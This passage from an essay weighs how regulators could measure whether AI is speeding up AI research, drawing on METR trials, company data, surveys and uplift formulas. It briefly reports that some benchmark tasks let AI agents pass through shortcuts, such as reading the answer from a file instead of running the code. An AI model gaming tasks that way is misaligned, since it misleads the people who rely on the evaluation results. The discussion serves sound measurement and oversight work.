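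These rates apply only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegate only what they expect agents to handle, the success rate will be higher than it would be for research as a whole. The rate can also stay flat while agents improve, because researchers give them harder work. And it doesn't show how much time the agents saved. A researcher who spends an hour explaining a task and another hour checking the result may have saved little time even if the agent succeeded.

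OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex, its coding agent, grew. But the company's computing power grew a lot over the same period, which would have let people run more experiments even without better AI. The count also treats trivial and important experiments equally.

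Less formal evidence also suggests that agents have taken over some of the work of solving technical problems. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. Again, this evidence doesn't show how much time the agents save.

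Records like these can show the effect of a new rule almost at once. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to models of that class in one kind of training fell by 59%, while other models' share of the same work grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A regulator who restricted one type of research would want to know quickly whether a company had slowed down or just moved its chips elsewhere, and a productivity trial could not have shown that.

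OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added measures that come closer to what a regulator would need. They include how researchers divide their time, how spending on agents compares with the cost of human labor, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. Data on time use would help convert task speedups into researcher uplift, and the index could be compared with Anthropic's trend. Like METR's, the index would still show only a change over time.

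### What surveys add

Survey respondents can report directly on what logs leave out, such as whether the extra work was worth doing. A survey is also cheap enough to repeat across a whole company. In May 2026, METR published a survey that was larger and more detailed than the AI companies' own surveys. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average, and half of them regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

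METR found its survey respondents through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI or interested in measuring it, so the results may not hold for technical workers in general. It is even less certain that they hold for staff at frontier companies. A company surveying its own employees could avoid much of this problem by choosing people at random and getting most of them to answer.

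The median respondent to the survey in the previous section reported working about three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR expected such a gap. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken days, but if the project hardly needed one, the gain in value is small. On one version of the value question, the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

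METR gives several reasons to doubt these numbers. Respondents had to do the hard task of imagining how their month would have gone without AI. Surveys have also generally shown larger gains than field experiments. METR can't say how much of that difference is exaggeration, because most of the experiments tested weaker AI systems, from 2024 or earlier. METR's own employees gave low answers. They may have corrected for a known bias or overcorrected for it, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR leans slightly toward the first explanation.

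The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median was 29% of a month's salary for a month's access, which is compatible with a large benefit. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the value of faster work.

Anthropic's own surveys have been smaller. Those in its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

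METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone. The outside review caught errors in the survey, and separate evidence showed that those errors had not led to the wrong answer. A regulator who received only the company's report would have had neither the review nor the other evidence.

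### What company data and trials can each show

The sources differ in what they measure and in how far they can show that AI was the cause.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend | How fast a company's models improve on clearly defined tasks | How much of the change comes from AI, and whether it carries over to other work |
| Agent running time | How much work people hand to AI | Whether the work is useful |
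| Success on delegated tasks | How often agents finish what people give them | Tasks nobody delegates, and the time people save |
| Experiments run | How active researchers are | The value of the experiments, and the effect of extra computing power |
| Staff survey | How much people think AI helps | Whether they are right |
| Randomized trial | How much allowing AI changes the time that particular tasks take | The effect on other tasks and on the company's overall pace |

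Company data are the better choice for a regulator who mainly wants early warning. If the benchmark trend, the running time of agents and the number of experiments all rise sharply within a few months, the regulator has reason to look more closely, whatever the cause. It would have to choose the measures in advance so that companies could not switch to whichever looked best. It would also need the scores of unreleased models, since the scores of released models can misrepresent the trend.

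The data are least useful when a rule depends on AI being the cause. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would also come from companies where AI use, headcount and computing power were growing together. An assessor can rule out some explanations, as METR did with training compute, but has to estimate the effects of the rest.

A trial could test such an estimate. If AI accounts for about 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, as METR guesses, the company's researchers should be getting a large uplift, though somewhat less than Kwa's 3.5x. METR's guess would look doubtful if a trial on a representative sample of their tasks found that AI made them only 1.2 times as fast. But a trial of individual tasks could miss the benefits of running many agents at once, or of experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted. If most of the benefit came from those, AI could still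 be the main cause of the faster pace. A large speedup would make the guess more credible but wouldn't prove it, because a shortage of computing power could still limit the company's pace.

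## Whether a usable comparison group still exists

A trial can isolate AI's effect only if some of the work is done without AI, or at least with a weaker system. METR tried to run such a trial for a second time in August 2025 and found that many programmers no longer wanted to take part. Frontier developers, whose staff now leave most of their coding to AI, would face the same problem as soon as a mandate took effect.

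### METR's second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong in METR's later trial. Its 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked in 143 code repositories. Ten had returned from the first trial, and the 47 new recruits came from a more varied set of projects, some of them smaller or newer. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

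Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR considers these data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect had grown since early 2025.

The main obstacle to a usable comparison group was that people refused to take part. The trial asked developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share said they did not want to. Those who expect the most from AI have the most to lose by joining, so the trial was missing the people AI may have sped up the most. One participant in the first trial was torn between wanting to help update the results and enjoying working with AI.

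Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Making developers describe a task before its random assignment stops them from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but it can't stop them from keeping a task out of the trial.

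Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish those randomly assigned to the no-AI arm, and one developer finished none of them. An unfinished task has no completion time, so it drops out of the comparison. If developers give up on the hardest no-AI tasks, the remaining ones will be easier than those in the AI arm, and AI will look less useful than it is.

The cut in pay gave participants less reason to work without AI. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that participants refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that pay contributed. Pay fell while the tools were improving, so the trial can't show how much each mattered. If lower pay caused many of the refusals, paying more would prevent some of them.

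Finally, AI agents made it hard to say how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, does something else while the agent runs for 90 minutes, and spends 20 minutes checking the result. The task has taken 30 minutes of the developer's attention but two hours by the clock. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI has either doubled the developer's speed or halved it, depending on which time the developer records. METR considers its time records unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

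### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

A few missing tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight ordinary ones each take five hours by hand and four with AI. The other two, like the one the participant described, each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

| Tasks the developer submits | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
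| All ten | 80 hours | 36 hours | 2.2x |
| All but one of the long tasks | 60 hours | 34 hours | 1.8x |
| Only the eight ordinary tasks | 40 hours | 32 hours | 1.25x |

A developer who withholds two tasks out of ten reduces the measured speedup from 2.2x to 1.25x. The size of the drop depends partly on the method. METR's regression uses the logarithm of time, which gives every task the same weight regardless of length. It would give a speedup of about 1.9x with all ten tasks and still 1.25x with the remaining eight. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

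METR says that selection seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But as the example shows, the bias can still be large if the missing tasks are long and AI is very good at them.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, outside analyst TFD (2026) used METR's released data to try to estimate how much difference this could have made. Across the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI allowed. The reduction was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. A second model, which let the effect vary by developer, gave a 25% reduction for the developer whom AI helped most.

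TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half resembled the cases where AI had helped most. The gap between the two kinds of task is 7 percentage points. Adding it to the missing half of the tasks raises that half from 6% to 13%, for an overall average of 9.5%. The same step for the most favorable developer raises the missing half from 25% to 32%, for an average of 28.5%. The midpoint of those averages is about 19%, and TFD's more exact calculation gives 20%, a speedup of 1.25x.

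This calculation was deliberately designed to produce a large number. TFD picked the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a bigger difference, gave no confidence intervals, and warned that the calculation can't truly correct for missing data. The result is still far below the threefold speedup that the median respondent to METR's 2026 survey reported. However, TFD could extrapolate only from tasks people were willing to submit. If developers withheld every task that AI would shorten by 90%, such as from 20 hours to two, the data would show none of those savings.

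### Whether an order would solve the problem

An employer has more power over participants than METR did. A company could choose staff at random, make participation a condition of the job, and draw tasks from its own list of planned work to stop staff from holding back their favorites. This would deal with most of the refusals but work less well against withholding, because research tasks often begin as unwritten ideas. A researcher who expects to be assigned to work without AI can wait until the trial is over to write an idea down.

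Effort is harder to require. Engineers who resent working without AI may put off the no-AI tasks or do them slowly, and the company has no record of how long each task should have taken. Unfinished tasks lower the measured speedup, but slow work in the no-AI arm raises it. If someone spends ten hours on a six-hour job because they see no reason to hurry, a colleague who does a similar job in four hours with AI will appear to be 2.5 times as fast, when the true figure is 1.5.

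A regulator's order cannot restore skills that people have lost. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers used to AI would now be much slower without it than engineers were before they had it. Its illustration is a set of tasks that took people eight hours in 2024 and now take them 20 without AI. If such a task takes four hours with AI, the speedup is 2x compared with the engineer of 2024 but 5x compared with the same engineer working unaided today.

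Both figures would be correct. A trial with current staff would produce the 5x figure, which measures how much a company would lose if it suddenly had to do without AI. But the 2x figure is the relevant one for a rule like Anthropic's, which compares today's pace with the pace before AI contributed much.

The code has changed as well as the people. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, so an engineer who has to change some of it by hand may be reading it for the first time. A company could give engineers a few weeks to practice working without AI before it starts measuring. They would regain some of their speed, but this would add weeks of slower work to every trial, and nobody could be sure that they were back to their old level.

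METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped its participants, because the worst problems in its trial made AI look less useful. A regulator's order would remove some of that bias but leave the biases that make AI look more useful, so the regulator could no longer tell whether the result was too low or too high.

The order would also have to define "without AI." For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 who had run or were running studies of how AI affects people's performance. Some studies gave the comparison group a basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so any speedup is relative to some earlier tool. Many of the studies were about biology,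 and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Still, at a company where AI also reviews code and answers questions about it, someone would have to decide which of these services the comparison group could keep.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

Another option is to let everyone use AI but randomly assign each person an older or newer model. People have less reason to refuse and don't need to relearn forgotten skills. The result shows how much more the newer model helps than the older one.

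METR tried this in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an earlier model also made by Anthropic. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to shorten the running time of the same script for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a reported speedup of 1.8x.

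The design avoids several of the problems in METR's second trial. Participants were assigned a single task, so they could not hold back tasks that suited AI, and everyone had an AI model to work with. Counting active human time also settles which hours to log, although it leaves out the time an agent spends running. That is reasonable if people have other work to do in the meantime, but less so if they have to wait for the result.

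The speedup also depends on the performance level used to compare the groups. If people with Opus 4.6 had made all their progress in the first five hours, they would have reached their eight-hour result by then, and Fable 5 would have saved only 0.6 hours, a speedup of 1.1x. If they were still improving steadily at the end, 1.8x would be a fair description. The speedup can't be calculated at levels that people with the older model never reach, though the newer model may matter most there. A regulator using this method should therefore fix the target level in advance and ask for each group's progress over the whole eight hours.

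METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research and does not necessarily reflect the whole organization's views. The pilot is better evidence that such a trial is possible than that Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as fast, because it used only one optimization task, which cannot represent research as a whole.

Evidence from everyday work looks different. A US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days starting June 12, 2026, three days after its release. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses this as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's conditions much as a random draw would. Most users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability.

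Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub and counted how many of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) the project accepted within seven days. Hua then subtracted the change among 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, to allow for anything that affected all programmers in those weeks. Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from a 1.4-point fall to a 4.3-point rise. The Fable 5 users opened about five pull requests a day before, during and after the suspension.

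The acceptance rate was a poor test of the model because it had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, projects already accepted 93% of these users' pull requests within a week. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, authors had accepted 95% themselves, usually with no approval from anyone else. The rate could therefore stay the same even if the work had become much faster or better.

The number of accepted changes is more informative. Across six other model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched to the new model got 2.4% more changes accepted per week than developers who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. If an upgrade had made people 1.8 times as fast at the same kind of work, and they had kept the same hours, the number should have risen by about 80%. People may have used the time for larger changes or for other work, which this count would miss. They also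 chose when to switch. And METR's pilot compared Fable 5 with an older model than the one most of Hua's users fell back on, so one would expect the pilot to find a larger difference. Still, the two findings are far enough apart to suggest that a typical upgrade speeds up ordinary coding by much less than 1.8x.

Companies could run a stronger version of this comparison with little disruption. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended studying products that companies release in stages, because the people still waiting for access form a comparison group. A frontier developer could give each new model to its own staff in random order over several weeks. Everyone would eventually get the model, and nobody would lose a tool they already had. However, the company would have to delay access for some of its researchers, and the comparison would end once everyone had the model.

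### Multiplying comparisons together

To work out how much faster research has become since before AI, a regulator would have to multiply the results of successive comparisons. If a first model makes a task 1.5 times as fast as no AI, and a second model makes it 1.8 times as fast as the first, the second model's speedup over no AI is 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7. For a longer chain of models:

total speedup = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

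Here s₁ compares using the first model with using no AI, and each later term compares a model with the one before it. The chain therefore still needs one good measurement against no AI. METR's first trial could supply it, with a figure of 0.84x for the tools of early 2025, but the trial covered only 16 programmers working on code they knew very well.

Errors grow as the chain gets longer. When speedups multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of independent errors. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for a chain of n equally precise results is √n times as wide as the interval for one result. The table assumes that each trial finds a speedup of 1.25x, with a 95% interval from 1.0x to 1.56x. The last column shows what the true total would be if every trial had overstated the speedup by 10%.

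| Number of trials in the chain | Estimated total speedup | 95% interval | True total if each trial is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25x | 1.0x to 1.6x | 1.1x |
| 4 | 2.4x | 1.6x to 3.8x | 1.7x |
| 8 | 6.0x | 3.2x to 11.2x | 2.8x |

Random errors partly cancel out because some trials come out too high and others too low, but errors that always go in the same direction compound. If each of eight trials overstates its result by 10%, the total is more than double the true value, which lies outside the interval. Eight trials is a realistic number, since Hua counted eight upgrades between February and September 2026 in Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet model families alone.

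The intervals of single trials may also be too narrow for this purpose. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis of METR's first trial, estimates what further trials might find if AI's effect varied between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Even with no change in AI, the results could then range from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more. Nobody knows whether trials of AI vary that much, but a chain combines trials on different people and different work, and each would add some of this extra variation.

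Changes in what people work on would introduce an error, probably in the same direction each time. METR made this point in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), which distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours a day on analysis and one hour on charts, and a new model makes charts ten times as fast but doesn't help with analysis. The old day's work now takes 7.1 hours, a speedup of 1.13x. But because charts are now so quick to make, the researcher starts spending four hours a day on them and four on analysis. With the old model, the new day's work would take 44 hours, so the speedup is 5.5x. The gain in value is probably somewhere in between, because the researcher didn't think the extra charts were worth making before.

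A trial that uses people's current work would produce a result close to the higher figure, and a chain of such trials would multiply the overstatement. Using the same tasks in every trial would prevent this, but those tasks would resemble real work less each year.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the comparison group within a study from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A trial of a new model against its predecessor has a usable comparison group, but its baseline moves with every release. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each trial showed a gain of 1.2x, the gains would compound to about 2.5x after five trials, without any single result looking alarming. The interviewees recommended that researchers state which earlier technology or way of working they compare AI with, and that the field agree on standard comparison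 conditions for common kinds of work.

A regulator could shorten the chain by choosing one older model as a permanent reference and comparing every new model with it directly. Each result would then have the error of one trial instead of eight. The developer would have to keep the old model and its compatible tools running. After two or three years, though, staff would be as reluctant to return to the old model as METR's participants were to work without AI, and they would be just as out of practice.

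*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, suggests doing without a live comparison group. Researchers would keep a fixed set of tasks, estimate how long each would take a person without AI, and have people do them with each new model. The post's example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would have taken an unaided engineer 80 hours in 2022. This method would tie every result directly to a pre-AI baseline, but it would not be a randomized trial, and the results would depend entirely on the estimates. If the interpreter would really have taken 50 hours, the speedup would be 1.6 times too high for every model tested on it. Because that error would be the same for each model, the trend in speedup could be more reliable than the speedup measured for any one model.

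### When the model changes during a trial

Even a single comparison can be misleading if the AI changes before the trial ends. Suppose a task takes six hours in the comparison arm. With AI, it takes four hours in the first half of the trial and two hours after an update. The average with AI is three hours, so the measured speedup is 2x, which is wrong for both the first version (1.5x) and the second (3x).

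Paskov and colleagues explain that the damage depends on who gets the update. If everyone gets it at once, the comparison between the arms can still be fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing system. If only some participants get it, people in the same arm are no longer under the same condition. The change can also be hard to notice. One interviewee planning a cybersecurity study found that a model had begun to refuse many more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

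Major changes in coding agents have come often enough to affect any trial that lasts several months. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) describes three large jumps in what these agents could do in the year from November 2025. Before Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month, Willison had to correct Anthropic's coding agent so often that it did not clearly save time. With the new model, the result was usually right the first time. Willison and many others spent December trying out the new tools and began using them for real work in January. A trial of Opus 4.5 in its first weeks would have measured people who were still learning to use it.

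The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a trial can suddenly lose one of its arms. In the three days before the directive, 82% of the pull requests from Hua's group named Fable 5. Fewer than 1% did during the suspension, and only 27% did in the two weeks after access returned. A trial that started on release day would have had three days of data before the suspension, and most participants would not have gone back to the model on their own once access returned.

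A frontier developer is in a better position than an outside researcher, because it controls its own models. It can keep a fixed version available to participants until the trial ends, and a regulator could require this. If a change is unavoidable, the experimenters can record which version each person used and analyze the periods before and after the change separately, though each estimate will be less precise because it uses less data.

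If a trial keeps the model version fixed and a much better model arrives in the third week of 12, participants have to work for nine more weeks without a tool that their colleagues are using. Some will ask to leave, and others will save the tasks best suited to the new model until the trial ends.

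## Which tasks could stand for AI research

A trial measures AI's effect only on the tasks it includes, even if its comparison group is fair. A regulator wants to know the effect on AI research as a whole, which includes deciding what to study as well as writing code. Coding tasks are the easiest to time and grade, but AI probably also helps most with them. Anthropic wrote in April 2026, in a passage Kwa quotes, that the acceleration from its Mythos Preview model was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. A trial of coding alone would probably exaggerate AI's effect on research.

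### Which parts of research a trial can time and grade

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. They treat coding as part of experiment design, but the table lists it separately because it is much easier to grade than the rest of that stage.

| Stage | A task that would fit in a trial | How to grade it | What it leaves out |
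|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Predict which of two methods will work better | Compare with known results | Inventing methods and deciding which problems matter |
| Experiment design | Plan an experiment to answer a given question | Blind review by experts | Whether the experiment would have worked |
| Coding | Implement a method or fix a bug | Automated tests and code review | How easily colleagues can build on the code |
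| Running | Find the cause of a past failure | Compare with the known cause | Noticing a new problem during a long training run |
| Analysis | Reproduce or interpret a result from supplied data | Compare with a checked answer | Deciding what to try next |

Ideas are the hardest part of research to test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* describes a test built from pairs of ideas in published papers, where the better idea is already known. In language processing, human experts picked the better one 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, and a specially trained AI system did so 64.4% of the time. Grading is automatic, but the test leaves out coming up with ideas and deciding which are worth testing, because people had already done both.

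Anthropic tested judgment more realistically by finding 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and asking its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, acting as judge and able to see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company could therefore make AI look much better or much worse than its researchers by choosing which moments to include.

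The work of running experiments is hard to test in a trial because it includes fixing serious failures, which are rare and unplanned. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic says finding it would normally take two to three days. To test that time saving in a trial, the company would have to recreate the failure and give it to people in both arms who had not seen it before.

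### Tasks that staff submit

In METR's first two trials, programmers submitted tasks from their own projects. This makes the work realistic, and participants know the background and care about the outcome. But the tasks vary in difficulty, so experimenters need many of them to isolate the effect of AI. Short tasks are also easier to fit into a trial than projects that take months. Participants may also hold back the tasks they least want to do without AI.

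A company could influence the result without breaking any rule. Managers who wanted a high figure could encourage staff to submit well-specified bug fixes, while those who wanted a low one could favor work on unusual internal systems that the model has little information about.

### Tasks that an outsider samples

An auditor could instead draw tasks at random from the company's list of planned work. The result would apply to everything on the list, and staff would have less chance to keep tasks out of the trial.

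*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to choose papers for a trial on reproducing published research. Each person choosing papers got a random subset in random order and went through it until they had enough papers that met written criteria. This limited their freedom to pick convenient papers. However, the machine-learning papers came from a list of award winners, so they can only represent award-winning papers on that list.

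A company's task list has similar gaps. It leaves out ideas nobody has written down, and some tasks on it may need one particular specialist. An auditor would also need access to confidential plans.

The way a company divides its work into entries can also distort the result. Suppose a list contains 90 bug fixes that take one hour each and ten experiments that take 30 hours each. AI makes the fixes three times as fast and the experiments 1.2 times as fast. All the work takes 390 hours without AI and 280 with it, a speedup of 1.4x. If the auditor draws entries at random and gives each the same weight in a regression like METR's, the expected result is about 2.7x, because nine in ten entries are bug fixes. Drawing entries with probability proportional to their expected hours lowers this to about 1.5x. Without that correction, a company could raise its measured speedup by splitting routine work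 into more entries.

### The same task for everyone

Giving both arms tasks of equal difficulty makes a comparison more precise, and a regulator can reuse the tasks at another company or a year later. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is an early set of fixed research tasks with human baselines. It compared the scores of AI agents with those of human experts, who spent eight hours at a time on seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent when each had 32 hours. A trial's time limit can therefore determine whether humans or AI agents score higher.

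RE-Bench compared AI with people, rather than people using AI with people working without it, but Chan and colleagues point out that any such benchmark could in principle be used for both comparisons. METR's November 2026 pilot compared people using two different models on a single optimization task. A regulator would want a wider range of tasks, such as the 20 that *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses to test AI agents, which include building and filtering training data.

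A fixed task requires no knowledge of the company's own code, and its goal is already chosen. Its scores are also easy to misread. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude tries to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These figures measure how much faster the program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. Anthropic warns that they also depend on how inefficient the original program was.

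A company that knows the tasks in advance can prepare for them. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers who keep testing an agent on the same benchmark adjust the agent's instructions, tools and time limits to fix the failures they see, which may not help with other work. In CORE-Bench Hard, a 45-task benchmark, they found errors in 15 tasks and 20 tasks that agents could solve through shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file instead of running the code. Tasks can also leak into a model's training data. A regulator could keep the tasks secret and replace some of them each time, while repeating the rest so that results can be compared over time.

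The best of these methods for measuring AI's current effect at one company is to have an outsider sample tasks from the company's list, weighted by hours. This method is the hardest to manipulate and stays close to the real work. Fixed tasks are better for comparing companies or following a trend. A trial could take most of its tasks from the company's list and add a few fixed ones.

### Measuring quality as well as time

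Nadgir and colleagues found that AI saved a lot of time in their trial, but they could not check whether the results were right. Five of the study's authors each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using an AI agent for five papers and no AI for the other five. The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did, so the true difference is probably larger.

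In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did everything after the initial setup on its own. This makes it especially important to check the answers, because a person who accepts a wrong answer after one hour looks more productive than one who finds the right answer in three hours. The researchers had no verified answers apart from the papers' published results, and they had deliberately included two papers that earlier reviewers could not reproduce perfectly.

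Poor work also takes up colleagues' time. Suppose AI cuts the time an engineer needs for a code change from six hours to three, but raises the reviewer's time from one hour to two and a half. The engineer is twice as fast, but the change now takes 5.5 hours of work in total instead of seven, a speedup of only about 1.3x. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code, so a trial there should count reviewers' hours.

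Other problems appear after the trial ends, when someone has to fix or extend the code. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If they were right, trials that measured only time would have overstated AI's benefit in 2025 and missed part of the improvement since then.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a 100-minute session in which 12 researchers did research tasks with AI. The session could not show whether AI had improved the research, because there was no group without AI and nobody scored the quality of the work. The paper recommends that future studies include an independent assessment of research quality and record the time people spend communicating, combining their work and checking it.

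A trial can combine time and quality by setting a standard in advance and measuring how long people take to reach it. Those who never reach it should stay in the results as unfinished. Alternatively, a trial can give everyone the same number of hours and grade the work on a scale. METR notes that scores on a scale can reveal differences between models with fewer observations than pass-or-fail results, because they also show how far apart two successful attempts are.

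### When AI changes which tasks people do

AI also changes which tasks people do. A trial then measures a smaller speedup on people's old tasks than on their new ones, as in the earlier example of the researcher's charts. In METR's analysis, the gain in value is normally between these two speedups.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer needs some of each. The best plan, with or without AI, is to spend four hours on each. This produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

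| What is compared | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67x |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24x |
| Time for the new day's work | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3x |

A figure based on the old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting effort to work that AI has made faster. Using the new tasks instead gives too high a figure, since the engineer would never have written four pull requests a day if each had taken five hours.

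Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the new-task figure can overstate the gain in value by any amount if people do a lot of work they would never have done without AI. They call such work "Cadillac tasks." Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an app in one hour that would have taken 300 hours by hand. The task speedup is 300x, even if the researcher would have spent at most two hours to get the app.

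Something similar may apply to the more than 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in April 2026, which greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic says such work would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

This is why results from tasks that people choose to do with AI can look so large. In a February analysis of seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift, which it expects to be substantially lower.

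A company's current task list contains the new tasks, so a sample from it will tend to give too high a figure. To get a lower bound, an auditor could also draw tasks from the company's records of a few years ago, if the old code is still available. The value of AI to researchers should then lie between the two results. But METR's ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The programmers in the 2025 trial did not know this, so the two results are not strict limits.

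### From task speedup to research acceleration

Suppose a trial finds that AI makes coding three times as fast, and coding took up half of researchers' time before AI. If they keep doing the same mix of work, four hours of coding shrink to one hour and 20 minutes, while the other four hours stay the same. An eight-hour day's work now takes five hours and 20 minutes:

researcher uplift = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5x

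Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, considers multiplying a task's share of time by its gain in speed. If coding takes half of people's time and becomes three times as fast, this method gives half of 200%, or 100% more output, when the true gain is 50%. The estimate also depends on when the company measures how people divide their time. After the speedup, coding takes only a quarter of the time spent on the same work. Using that quarter in the correct formula instead of the original half would give an uplift of 1.2x rather than 1.5x.

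Research acceleration is smaller again, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

research acceleration = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, an uplift of 1.5x gives 1.5^0.55, or about 1.25x. The next table repeats the calculation for other coding speedups.

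| Coding speedup | Researcher uplift | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.17x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| 10x | 1.82x | 1.39x |
| Coding takes no time | 2x | 1.46x |

Under these assumptions, faster coding alone could never double the pace of research. Researchers would also have to change what they do, or AI would have to speed up the other half of the job.

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt calls anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the acceleration from a 1.5x uplift between 1.13x and 1.33x. Greenblatt also applies the formula only to research on better methods, which in this estimate accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, and including them lowers the overall acceleration in the example from 1.25x to about 1.17x. This is why Greenblatt thinks doubling overall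 progress would take an uplift of about 5.3x, while Kwa, who doesn't adjust for larger training runs, gets 3.5x.

A trial should control how much computing power each arm uses. METR notes that computing power for experiments is a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research. If people with AI run twice as many experiments, some of their progress may come from the additional computing power. Giving both arms the same computing budget would prevent this, but the trial would then not measure any benefit of AI that depends on running more experiments.

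### Estimating uplift from the amount of code

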